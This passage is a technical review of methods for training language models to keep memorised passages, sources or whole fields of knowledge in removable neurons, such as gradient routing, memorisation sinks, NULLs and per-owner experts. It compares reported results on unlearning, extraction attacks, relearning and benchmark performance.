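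The findings would not show that a passage has its own neurons. A neuron that promotes "John" is useful in thousands of texts, and a memorised paragraph could result from many such neurons acting in the right order. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the OLMo family, the number grew from about 45,000 in a model with 1 billion parameters to 105,000 in one with 7 billion. The larger model has about 350,000 neurons, so an average neuron is kept active on roughly three tokens in ten, whereas a neuron reserved for one rare passage would be needed on almost none.

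Interpretable neurons would not show that an edit had removed the content. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The evidence that neurons have single jobs also comes mainly from strong activations, and a rarely seen passage might depend on weak ones. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised sub-networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the average loss rose by only 2.9%. But an average over ordinary text would hardly change if the model could no longer recite a few thousand rare passages. Repeating the experiment on passages a model is known to recite would show whether weak activations matter for them. If recitation stopped while the average loss stayed almost the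 same, a description of each neuron's main job would be a poor guide to which neurons to edit.

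## Training a model to keep memorised text in separate neurons

A developer can decide before training which neurons should hold a passage, rather than searching for them afterwards, and can delete those neurons later. The most direct way is to control which neurons each piece of training text can change.

### Sending updates to chosen neurons

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask on the gradients. The model makes its prediction as usual, and the mask affects only what it learns from the error. For a neuron with activation *a* and a mask value *m*, the layer passes on:

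m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as *a* but blocks gradients. The sum always equals *a*, so the prediction doesn't change. The neuron's input weights learn from the text when *m* is 1 but not when *m* is 0.

In their main language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers and steered learning from selected words in these stories towards those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the tree stories had no label, this method removed more than filtering out the labelled stories before training did. But performance on the other stories got worse as the researchers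 steered learning from more text towards the extra neurons.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the tolerance of missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Neurons trained on labelled tree stories also become active on unlabelled ones and reduce the model's error there, so the other neurons have less to learn.

Absorption has a harmful counterpart, in which the model comes to rely on the chosen neurons for ordinary text too. This evidently happened in their larger experiment, which routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on general web text by 1.94. After brief fine-tuning on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the increases were 0.18 for virology text and 0.03 for web text, so some of the effect specific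 to virology survived.

### Two failures with repeated stories

Ghosal and colleagues tried gradient masking on memorised passages. They used the TinyStories data described in the second section, in which 100 ordinary stories appear 128 times each and 20,000 appear once. In each feed-forward layer, the repeated stories could update only a set of memorisation neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining, general neurons.

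The model learned general language much worse than an ordinary model did, even with all its neurons in place. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training sequences, so the general neurons received no updates from 39% of the training text. Those sequences contained only 100 different stories, but an ordinary model trained with the repetitions still predicted unseen stories better than one trained without them.

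Deleting the memorisation neurons then raised the loss on unseen stories, and the increase grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. Training on unrepeated stories did not change the memorisation neurons, but these neurons still contributed to the predictions on those stories, and the general neurons learned to work with them.

Suppose a word's correct score on ordinary text is 1, and a memorisation neuron adds 0.3 to it. The general neurons then learn to add only 0.7. Deleting the memorisation neuron leaves a score of 0.7, whereas a model trained without that neuron would have learned to produce a score of 1.

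Ghosal and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect for a two-layer linear network in which only the output weights learn. The network trains once on the memorised example and then takes *N* steps on other examples, with a learning rate of γ. Let f₋ be the network after deletion of its memorisation neurons and f₀ a network that never saw the memorised example. For an input *x*, the theorem states:

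‖f₋(x) − f₀(x)‖ ≥ Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺ c²‖x‖

The theorem assumes that *c*, the smallest dot product between any two training inputs, is positive. The memorisation neurons therefore respond somewhat to every ordinary input, and the general neurons adjust to that response.

The researchers say the difference grows in proportion to *N*, but the bound grows only until about 1/γ steps. With γ = 0.01, the factor Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 1,000. The actual difference need not shrink with the bound. In the example above, if each step corrects 1% of the remaining error, the difference is 0.19 after 100 steps and settles at 0.3. The theorem shows that the dependence exists, but the evidence that it keeps growing comes from the experiment.

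The experiment was somewhat unfair to gradient masking. Ghosal and colleagues chose its settings by validation loss before deletion, but chose their own method's settings by the loss after deletion. They also measured the damage without the repair step that Cloud and colleagues had used.

### Removing a whole field of knowledge

Gradient masking has worked much better for a different purpose, removing a topic from a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In every block, they set aside 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of 32 attention heads for biology, then deleted them after training. A topic classifier labelled each article, and the label determined which parts of the model were used for prediction and which were updated.

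| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (3.7% of tokens) | All | Removable weights only |
| A random 10% of the other text | All except the removable weights | All except the removable weights |
| The rest, treated as unlabelled | All | All |

The second row counteracts co-adaptation because the model regularly runs without the weights that will later be removed. Shilov and colleagues also mask the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations. Masking an activation's gradient stops the error signal from passing through that neuron to earlier layers, which disrupts their learning, but still lets the text change the neuron's output vector.

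They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. To make losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a share of the ordinary model's full training compute.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
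|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they spent the same number of training steps on fewer subjects. Gradient masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related fields, but it reduced general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5% of training compute.

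The 1% figure overstates how much knowledge moved into the removable weights. Before deletion, the model's loss on biology was already no better than an ordinary model's after 15% of its training, so it had never learned the subject well. A looser version, which let biology text update more of the model, matched an ordinary model at 70% of its training before deletion and at 12% afterwards. A developer who wants a model that learns biology well but allows that knowledge to be removed would need something closer to the looser version.

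The removal held up fairly well against further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on a mixture of biology and other text, it took 350 steps to match the ordinary model's original loss on biology, the same number as the strictly filtered model. A trained model edited with RMU, a method that corrupts the internal representations of unwanted text, took only 50.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the content to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of these numbers:

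leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because a filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish just as an ordinary one does. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, the method's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the largest model tested, which had 64 million parameters, and was higher in smaller models. The method did make the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

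### Why a field is easier to separate than a passage

The success with biology and the failure with repeated stories are compatible because the two experiments had different goals. A developer who wants to remove a field can discard everything the model learns from text in that field, except what contributes to other subjects. With a repeated story, the developer wants to remove the wording but keep what the model learns from it about grammar and plot. Masking cannot separate the two, because it blocks or allows a text's whole update. It also withheld far more text from the general neurons in the story experiment (39% of sequences, compared with 3.7% of tokens for biology). In addition, only Shilov and colleagues trained the model to work without the removable neurons.

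Absorption probably also helps less with memorised passages than with topics such as biology. An unlabelled biology article shares much of its vocabulary with the labelled ones, so the biology neurons will respond to it. But an unlabelled memorised passage has its own wording, so neurons trained on other passages probably won't help predict it.

Shilov and colleagues also tested a variant that let all text update the attention layers and the neurons' output vectors, which they say closely resembles memorisation sinks. The variant kept more general knowledge than their main method, but both the main method and the filters gave a better trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing biology. The variant used one fixed set of neurons for all of biology, so it did not test the main feature of memorisation sinks, which is that each sequence gets a different set.

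*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the strict separation. It adds a small module of extra neurons to each feed-forward layer for every sensitive field. In the 800-million-parameter model, text from a field always updated that field's module and updated the rest of the model half of the time. On general text, training switched on a random module a fifth of the time, so that the model would work with or without it. Switching off the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language gave results close to those of separate models trained without these subjects.

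With half of the labels missing, the modular model's loss on removed fields matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model's loss matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call the research preliminary in a summary for the online forum LessWrong, and say that Anthropic has not applied it to production models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where it separates unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge.

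One module per field is practical for a handful of subjects, but not for thousands of passages.

### How memorisation sinks work

Ghosal and colleagues' own method lets every text update the general neurons and relies on the course of training to separate the memorised wording. It works as follows:

1. Divide the neurons of every feed-forward layer into backbone neurons, which are active on all text, and a pool of sink neurons.
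2. Give each training sequence an identity number. In the small experiments this was the story's place in the dataset. In the larger ones the researchers calculated it from the document's tokens, so that exact copies got the same number.
3. Use the number as the seed of a random number generator that picks which sinks to switch on. A repeated sequence therefore gets the same sinks every time.
4. Keep the other sinks at zero and train as usual. The sequence updates both the backbone and its active sinks.
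5. Switch off all the sinks when evaluating the model.

During training on a sequence *s*, the layer's output is:

FF(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ over the backbone + Σ mᵢ(s) × aᵢvᵢ over the sinks

The mask value mᵢ(s) is 1 if sink *i* is on for sequence *s* and 0 if it is off. At evaluation every mask value is 0.

In the main TinyStories experiment, 70% of the neurons belonged to the backbone and 30% were sinks, and each sequence switched on 30% of the sinks. The model had 4,096 neurons per layer, so the numbers for one layer are:

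| Group | Calculation | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.7 × 4,096 | 2,867 |
| Sink pool | 0.3 × 4,096 | 1,229 |
| Sinks on for one sequence | 0.3 × 1,229 | 369 |
| All neurons on for one sequence | 2,867 + 369 | 3,236 |
| Sinks that two sequences are expected to share | 0.3 × 369 | 111 |

The overlap varies by chance, but two sequences will almost always share between 80 and 140 sinks. Each sink is on for about 30 of the 100 repeated stories and about 6,000 of the others, so only the combination of 369 sinks is distinctive to a story. Switching off one story's sinks would also switch off about 30% of every other story's sinks. Ghosal and colleagues always switched off the whole pool, so their results concern removing memorised text in general.

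### Why specific wording collects in the sinks

Updates on other text partly overwrite what the model has stored of a repeated passage (see the second section). Backbone neurons take part in all of these updates, while each sink takes part in only 30%.

For example, suppose the story comes up every 40 steps. Each time, training raises the score of the correct next word by 1 through the backbone and by 1 through the story's sinks. Each step on other text lowers the backbone's contribution by 0.02, and lowers the sinks' contribution by the same amount if they are on. The backbone is on for all 39 steps between repetitions, so it loses 0.78 and keeps 0.22. The sinks are on for an average of 11.7 of those steps, so they lose 0.23 and keep 0.77. After ten repetitions, the sinks contribute 7.7 and the backbone 2.2.

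In practice the difference should grow further. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* points out that once the sinks predict the content well, little error remains, so further repetitions hardly push the backbone to learn it. Training on other text also keeps overwriting what the backbone has stored. The backbone still learns grammar and common phrases, because they appear in thousands of sequences and it is active for all of them.

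Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a simplified layer in which only the output vectors learn. Training lasts *T* steps, *k* of them on the memorised sequence, and the sinks are on for a share *p* of the other steps. The theorem limits how much each group can add to the score of the memorised next word:

backbone ≤ γk(1 − c_min) − γ(T − k)ε × c_min

sinks ≥ γk(1 − c_max) − γ(T − k)pε × c_max

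In these formulas, ε measures how similar the neurons' activations are on the memorised sequence and on other text, and c_min and c_max are lower and upper limits on the probability the model gives any word. The theorem guarantees that the sinks hold more than the backbone only if *p* is below c_min/c_max. At *p* = 0.3, this requires the upper limit to be less than about 3.3 times the lower one. Trained language models give some words a probability near 1 and most words almost none, so the theorem does not cover them. It supports the direction of the effect but does not justify the published setting.

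In one test, researchers trained models on the same story every 40 steps and tracked the loss on it. Late in training, an ordinary model's loss still rose and fell widely as it learned and forgot the story. In a model with sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* reports another test, on a quarter of Wikipedia, that varied how many sinks two articles shared. When articles shared fewer sinks, the model recalled more facts from an article while that article's sinks were on, and slightly less of this information ended up in the backbone.

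The changing masks also limit co-adaptation, since the backbone can't rely on any particular sink being active. They may not remove it completely, because 369 sinks are active at any time during training. The backbone is never trained without active sinks, and it could still adjust to their average output.

### Results on children's stories and web text

On TinyStories, the model with its sinks turned off predicted unseen stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. It also did better than an ordinary model trained without the repeated stories, so the backbone had kept the general knowledge of language it learned from them. This is the method's clearest advantage over gradient masking.

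The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the sinks off, the loss was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories, so by this measure about a third of the memorisation remained outside the sinks. The loss on the repeated stories rose again late in training, which fits the idea that the backbone first stores some of the wording and later loses it. Turning off the sinks gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than pruning or integrated gradients, the two methods that Ghosal and colleagues had applied to ordinary models after training.

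They then trained two larger SmolLM-type models, one with 360 million parameters on 1 billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection. They added 5,000 TinyStories documents and repeated them, as a developer might do to help a model learn a rare kind of text. For comparison, they also trained ordinary models, some with the repeated stories and some that saw each story once.

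Turning the sinks off closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones. Performance on unseen stories was comparable to, or better than, that of a model trained on each story once. The method therefore reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it, and it kept the benefit of repetition. The reduction was larger when the researchers repeated the stories 20 times.

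Closing half of the gap between a model's loss on repeated stories and its loss on unseen ones can make the model much less likely to recite the repeated stories. Ghosal and colleagues report that an ordinary model's loss was about 200 times lower on repeated stories than on unseen ones. If the loss on unseen stories were 1.5, the loss on repeated ones would be 0.0075, and a 32-token continuation sampled from the model would have a 79% chance of matching the story exactly. Closing half of the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 0.75 and lower that chance to about one in 30 billion. But the researchers report only average losses, not how many stories the models could still recite, so a few stories could remain fully memorised.

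Both models also had very little training for their size. The larger one was trained on just over one token per parameter, whereas Shilov and colleagues used about 20. With longer training, the backbone might lose more of the memorised wording, or it might learn more of it.

### Mask settings, model size and wrong identities

Ghosal and colleagues also varied the method's settings, again on TinyStories. Of the values they tried, switching on 30% of the sinks for each sequence worked best. At 70% the separation failed, probably because each sink then took part in most of the updates for other sequences and was no longer protected from interference.

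The sinks isolated memorised text in models of every size tested, but validation loss increased more in smaller models. One likely reason is that a small model has less spare capacity when it loses 30% of its neurons for evaluation. Even in small models, the sinks gave a better trade-off than the methods applied after training.

The method also depends on giving every repetition of a passage the same identity. In a test of this, a repeated story had a set chance of being given the wrong identity each time it appeared. The method tolerated errors in 10% of a story's 128 appearances, or about 13. With errors in 50%, the sinks isolated the story much less well. A wrong identity switches on only about 30% of the right sinks, while the backbone is on every time and keeps learning the wording.

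Real training data may contain many more errors of this kind. If a document's identity is calculated from its exact tokens, changing one token changes the identity, so a lightly edited copy of an article would get a different set of sinks. Recited passages such as software licences and website boilerplate are harder to handle because the same passage appears in thousands of different documents. Only the backbone neurons would be active on every copy, and they would probably learn the passage as general text. Grouping near-copies before training would help with edited articles, but shared passages would need their own identities within each document.

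### What remains untested

Ghosal and colleagues did not try to extract the stories with adversarial prompts, which are unusual inputs chosen to make a model reveal hidden content, and left this to future work. The loss figures show that some memorisation remains, so a low probability of recitation under ordinary prompts is weaker evidence for this method than it would be for a model that never saw the stories. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* tested the later per-source version against both adversarial prompts and retraining.

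They also did not determine where the remaining memorisation lies. The sinks exist only in feed-forward layers, while the attention layers are active on all text and can store some of the wording. A first step would be to switch off each attention layer's contribution on the repeated stories, with unseen stories as a control. If attention holds much of what remains, adding more sink neurons may not help, and the method might also need attention heads that switch on for particular sequences.

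## Giving each document or source its own neurons

Ghosal and colleagues always switched off the whole pool of sinks, but a publisher or private individual usually wants a developer to remove one source. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs), the same researchers adapted memorisation sinks to such requests. NULLs keep using the sinks after training, and a developer can switch off those assigned to a single article or book.

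### A mask for every source

A source is any unit of text that somebody may later want to remove, such as a document, a publisher's whole output or a cluster of documents on one topic. Training works as it does for memorisation sinks, except that the seed for a document's mask is its source's identifier. In the Wikipedia experiment, this was the article's title. The same identifier always gives the same mask, so nobody has to store the masks. After training, the developer uses the masks as follows:

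1. To answer a prompt, find the source closest to it and switch on that source's sinks.
2. To remove a source, stop applying its mask and apply the next-closest source's mask instead.
3. To remove it permanently, set the weights of its sinks to zero.

The researchers also prevented attention from crossing between documents in the same training sequence, because text from one article could otherwise affect what the model stored in another article's sinks.

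The NULLs paper says the earlier memorisation sinks had no link to where a text came from. This is slightly overstated, because the earlier sinks' masks also depended on an identity number for each sequence. In NULLs, by contrast, each mask stands for a source that someone might ask a developer to remove, the sinks stay in use after training, and the masks overlap far less. The table compares one layer of the main TinyStories experiment with one layer of the Wikipedia model.

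| | Memorisation sinks | NULLs on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unit with its own mask | One training sequence | One article |
| Backbone neurons | 2,867 | 500 |
| Neurons in the sink pool | 1,229 | 8,000 |
| Sinks on for one unit | 369 | 100 |
| Sinks that two units are expected to share | 111 | 1.25 |
| Sinks on during evaluation | None | Those of one article |

### What an article has to itself

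The paper gives the overlap between masks but does not work out what it means for deletion. The following figures come from its settings, on the assumption that the masks are random. For two articles, and for the roughly 6 million articles in the training data:

expected shared sinks = 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25

articles that use each sink = 6,000,000 × 100/8,000 = 75,000

About 28% of article pairs share no sink neurons, but each sink neuron is assigned to tens of thousands of articles, so no article has a neuron to itself. Each article is assigned a combination of 100 neurons. There are about 10²³² possible combinations, so two articles will practically never get the same one.

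This matters little if the developer merely stops applying an article's mask, because the other articles can still use all their sinks. Permanent removal is different. Zeroing the sinks of *k* unrelated articles disables this share of the pool:

share disabled = 1 − (1 − 100/8,000)ᵏ

| Articles removed permanently | Share of the sink pool disabled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 55 | 50% |
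| 100 | 72% |
| 200 | 92% |

Each remaining article loses the same share of its own sinks, on average. After 55 deletions out of 6 million articles, the model would have only half the sinks it learned to use for any given article. The researchers propose zeroing, but in all their experiments they switched a source off by applying another source's mask, so nobody knows how much damage a single permanent deletion does.

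Sharing also limits how much the model can store about each article. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store about 330 to 600 bits per article if it stores nothing else. By the estimate in the second section, that is enough for two or three short passages of natural text. A model of this size could learn some facts from most articles but could not reproduce them all word for word.

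### Removing one Wikipedia article

The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on seven passes over Wikipedia. To test its knowledge, they extracted factual sentences with at least two named entities and had GPT-5 turn each one into a fill-in-the-blank question with several plausible wrong answers. They scored the answers with the inverse of the truth ratio R from the first section, so an R of 0.2 becomes a score of 5, and counted a fact as recalled if its score was above 1.

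They first compared 200 facts that occur in several articles with 200 that occur in only one. For each fact they tested the model with the right article's sinks on, and then with those of the next-closest article. The ratios for shared facts hardly changed. Most of the ratios for single-article facts fell to nearly zero, but some stayed high.

To find out why, they trained another model without the target articles and used it to divide the single-article facts into two groups. They called the facts this model could not predict "unique" and the rest "inferred". For instance, a model that has never read the article about a French mayor may still predict that she was born in France.

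Switching off an article's sinks gave about the same average ratios as retraining for all three kinds of fact. Recall dropped sharply for unique facts but not for inferred or shared ones. The facts were grouped by the retrained model's scores, so that model was bound to do badly on unique facts and well on inferred ones. The model with its sinks switched off did not have to follow this pattern, so the agreement is good evidence that the method removes roughly what retraining would. The ratios are averages, though, so a few unique facts could still be recoverable.

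The test also leaves some doubt about what the backbone has learned, because turning on another article's sinks may make the model favour that article's facts. If a question asks where one footballer was born, the sinks for a second footballer could promote the second player's birthplace and hide some of what the backbone knows about the first. The comparison with retraining is probably still fair. The researchers suggest that the retrained model may infer some facts from the next-closest article, which implies that it used neighbouring sinks too. Testing the model with the whole pool off would show what the backbone can recall by itself.

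For comparison, the researchers tried to remove articles from a trained model with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the target text less well, and with NPO, a more stable variant. Over up to five passes through an article, both methods reduced recall of facts in similar articles about as fast as recall of the article's own facts. Both are fairly simple baselines, and BalancedSubnet, which avoids weights that are important for other text, would have been a stronger one.

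### Removing the Harry Potter books

The second experiment tested a much larger source. The researchers trained a model of the same size on 3.8 billion tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, and on the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic, gave each cluster a mask, and treated the books as one more cluster. A comparison model was trained only on C4.

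With the books' sinks on, the model predicted the books' text better than the comparison model did and scored higher on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. With the next-closest cluster's sinks on instead, it matched the comparison model on both tests. When prompted with part of the first book's opening sentence, the version with the books' sinks mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which was in the prompt. The version without the books' sinks wrote about a city council.

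The model may still know about Harry Potter even if it matches the comparison model, because C4 may well contain pages about the series and both models could have learned from them. This is the intended result if the aim is to remove the books, but a developer who wanted to remove the subject would need to do more.

The researchers then tried to recover the text in two ways. They first searched for adversarial prompts, using an algorithm that changes a prompt token by token to make the target text more likely. They measured the result with the adversarial compression ratio:

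compression ratio = length of the reproduced text / length of the shortest prompt that produces it

If five tokens are enough to make a model produce a 20-token sentence, the ratio of sentence length to prompt length is 4, which suggests that the model has stored the sentence. If the shortest working prompt has 40 tokens, the ratio is 0.5, and the prompt itself may contain the answer. With the books' sinks turned off, the ratios were comparable to those of the model that had not been trained on the books.

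In the second attack, relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. With the books' sinks off, the model learned at about the same rate as the comparison model. An ordinary transformer edited with NPO recovered within ten steps, as models often do after such edits.

These attacks assume that the attacker cannot switch on the books' sinks. Someone who has the weights and knows how the developer generated the masks could recreate the right mask from the source's identifier, without an adversarial prompt or fine-tuning. The results therefore apply best to a model behind a company's own interface. For a public release, the developer would have to zero the sinks, and the researchers did not test that version against either attack.

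### Pool size and general ability

To see how the number of sinks affects recall, the researchers also trained models on a quarter of Wikipedia, increasing the sinks per article from 50 to 250 while keeping the overlap ratio fixed. The average truth ratio for single-article facts rose from about 1 to 5.8 with the right sinks on, but showed no consistent trend with them off. More sinks thus helped the model learn more from each article without making the knowledge harder to switch off.

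Part of this gain comes from having more weights, because the pool has to grow with the masks to keep the overlap ratio fixed. At the main experiment's ratio, 50 sinks per article require a pool of 4,000 neurons per layer, and 250 require 20,000.

On four standard benchmarks, the model did about as well as an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters.

| Benchmark | NULLs | Ordinary transformer | Random guessing |
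|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.8% | 43.4% | 25% |
| SciQ (science) | 63.9% | 63.1% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 64.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50% |

Both models score close to chance on Winogrande, so that benchmark would be unlikely to show a loss of ability. The other three benchmarks are more informative and show no clear loss. The two kinds of model also had similar truth ratios on single-article facts from Wikipedia.

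This result is better than it may seem, because the Wikipedia model uses only 600 of the 8,500 neurons in each layer for any one text. The published code does not save computation this way, because it calculates all 8,500 activations and then multiplies most of them by zero.

### What the design costs

To answer a question, a NULL has to select which source's sinks to switch on. The researchers propose representing each source by the average of the model's internal vectors for its training text, then choosing the source whose average is most similar to the prompt. But in the tests with the right sinks on, they supplied the mask themselves. The results therefore show what the model can recall when the correct article's sinks are on, and the paper does not report how often the search would find that article among 6 million. Asking which of two obscure politicians was born first would require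 two articles, but the model activates the sinks of only one. The researchers leave such questions to future work.

Content that a developer has switched off also remains in the weights, so the removal works only while the developer withholds the mask. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), El Feghali, Patel and colleagues describe a way to withhold content even after releasing the weights. Authorised users have a secret key for swapping certain attention heads and feed-forward neurons between layers, which affects about 5% of the weights. After training on 400 invented biographies, a model with 180 million parameters recalled all the facts correctly with the key and none without it. They also report that their models resist extraction by fine-tuning. However, the method does not delete the private content, and it separates levels of access rather than individual documents.

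The developer also has to define the sources before training. A home address that someone wants removed may appear in one paragraph of a long article, or in twenty articles by different people. In the first case, switching off the source removes too much. In the second, the backbone may have learned the address because it appeared in many sources. Switching off all twenty would then not remove it, although retraining without them would. The researchers tested removing single articles and one cluster, so the match they found with retraining does not cover this case.

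It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, because this training could copy facts from the sinks into the backbone. The researchers did not test models with more than about 1 billion parameters.

### Extra neurons for each topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple separated rare knowledge for a different reason, which was to let small models on phones use more knowledge than fits in fast memory (*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, 2025). They divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters and kept splitting each cluster into 16 smaller ones, reaching 65,536 clusters at the fourth level. Each cluster can have its own block of feed-forward neurons. For each prompt, the system finds the closest cluster at each level and adds those clusters' blocks to a small base model.

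A base model of 160 million parameters uses blocks of 256, 64 and 16 neurons per layer for the first three levels of clusters and none for the fourth. These blocks add 336 neurons per layer, or about 18 million parameters, from a bank of 4.6 billion. A third-level cluster contains an average of about 780,000 documents, which all share one block of 16 neurons per layer, so the block can separate a topic but cannot isolate a single document.

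Pouransari and colleagues tested the models on benchmarks that require specific knowledge. As a control, they trained a generic block of the same size that the model could use for any text.

| Base model | No extra neurons | Generic block | Blocks for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

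The generic block accounts for only a small part of the improvement, so choosing neurons by topic helps. On benchmarks that mostly need common knowledge, the topic blocks scored at most 0.8 percentage points higher than the generic one.

The benefit was especially large for rare facts. On the atomic numbers of the fifth of chemical elements that appear least often in the training data, the largest base model got 17% right without the topic blocks and 83% with them. This is some of the most direct evidence that rare facts benefit from neurons that unrelated text does not overwrite. The researchers also tried storing the extra knowledge in low-rank changes to existing weights or in learned inputs to attention, but feed-forward neurons worked best at every size. This shows that feed-forward neurons are a good place to store knowledge deliberately, but not that ordinary training stores it there.

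The evidence on removal is more limited. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. A sixteenth of the bank corresponds to about 200 million documents on average, and the researchers did not report what else the model could no longer answer. The base model had also trained on 1.1 trillion tokens from the same collection before they added the bank, so it may have kept some of the blocked knowledge. Training the base model and the bank together from the start would avoid this problem, and it lowered the smallest model's score on specific knowledge only slightly, from 40.3% to 39.6%.

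In other respects the design is more practical than NULLs. Choosing and loading the blocks once per answer added about 5% to the time needed to generate 40 tokens. Fetching the wrong blocks generally left the model no worse than fetching none. Developers can also add a bank to an existing model, although anything that model had already memorised would stay in its original weights. Adding one to Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, raised its accuracy on atomic numbers from 1.7% to 49.2%.

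A developer can also keep the knowledge outside the weights, in a database that the model fetches text from, and simply delete a document from it. With the 410-million-parameter model, fetching Wikipedia text gave 41.6% on specific knowledge, topic blocks gave 44.5%, and using both gave 45.7%. Jaiswal and colleagues, also at Apple, make feed-forward layers loadable from storage too, but theirs depend only on the current token, so removing an entry would affect a word wherever it appears and could not remove a document.

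### One expert for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates sources much more strictly. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each block has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses which ones process each token. Each data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters, adds a copy of its feed-forward layers, and trains only that copy and its entry in the router on private data. The owners then combine their experts into one model without sharing their data.

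Only the expert and its router entry are trained on an owner's data, so deleting them removes the data's influence completely. NULLs don't guarantee this, because training on each source also updates the backbone.

The combined model had eight experts, one public and seven trained on collections such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but in their results table the average score across ten categories of tasks and general benchmarks rises by 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4. Much of this gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

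Strict separation prevents the experts from learning together. In a smaller test with four experts, training them separately used computation more efficiently than joint training, but used data less efficiently. The combined model scored 47.8 on average. A mixture of experts trained on all the data at once scored 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 when it saw as much data as the separate experts had, which took twice the computation.

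An expert can also reveal its owner's data while it remains in the model. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model, which had not seen them, 1.6% from a model trained on them directly, and 0.7% from the combined model. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights.

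Size is the main obstacle to using this design for single documents. The seven private experts add 30 billion parameters, or about 4.3 billion each, so one for every Wikipedia article would require about 26 quadrillion. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces the full experts with low-rank versions, which store only a compact approximation of how each expert differs from the public one. This kept or improved performance on most benchmarks with a third of the memory, but the saving is far too small to cover millions of sources.

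### Newer designs with fewer labels or broader modules

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) removes the need to assign experts to owners or subjects. Its model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. During training, all tokens in a document must use experts from the same limited group, and the router learns which group to use for each document. Experts then specialise in subjects such as mathematics, whereas in a standard mixture they tend to specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation.

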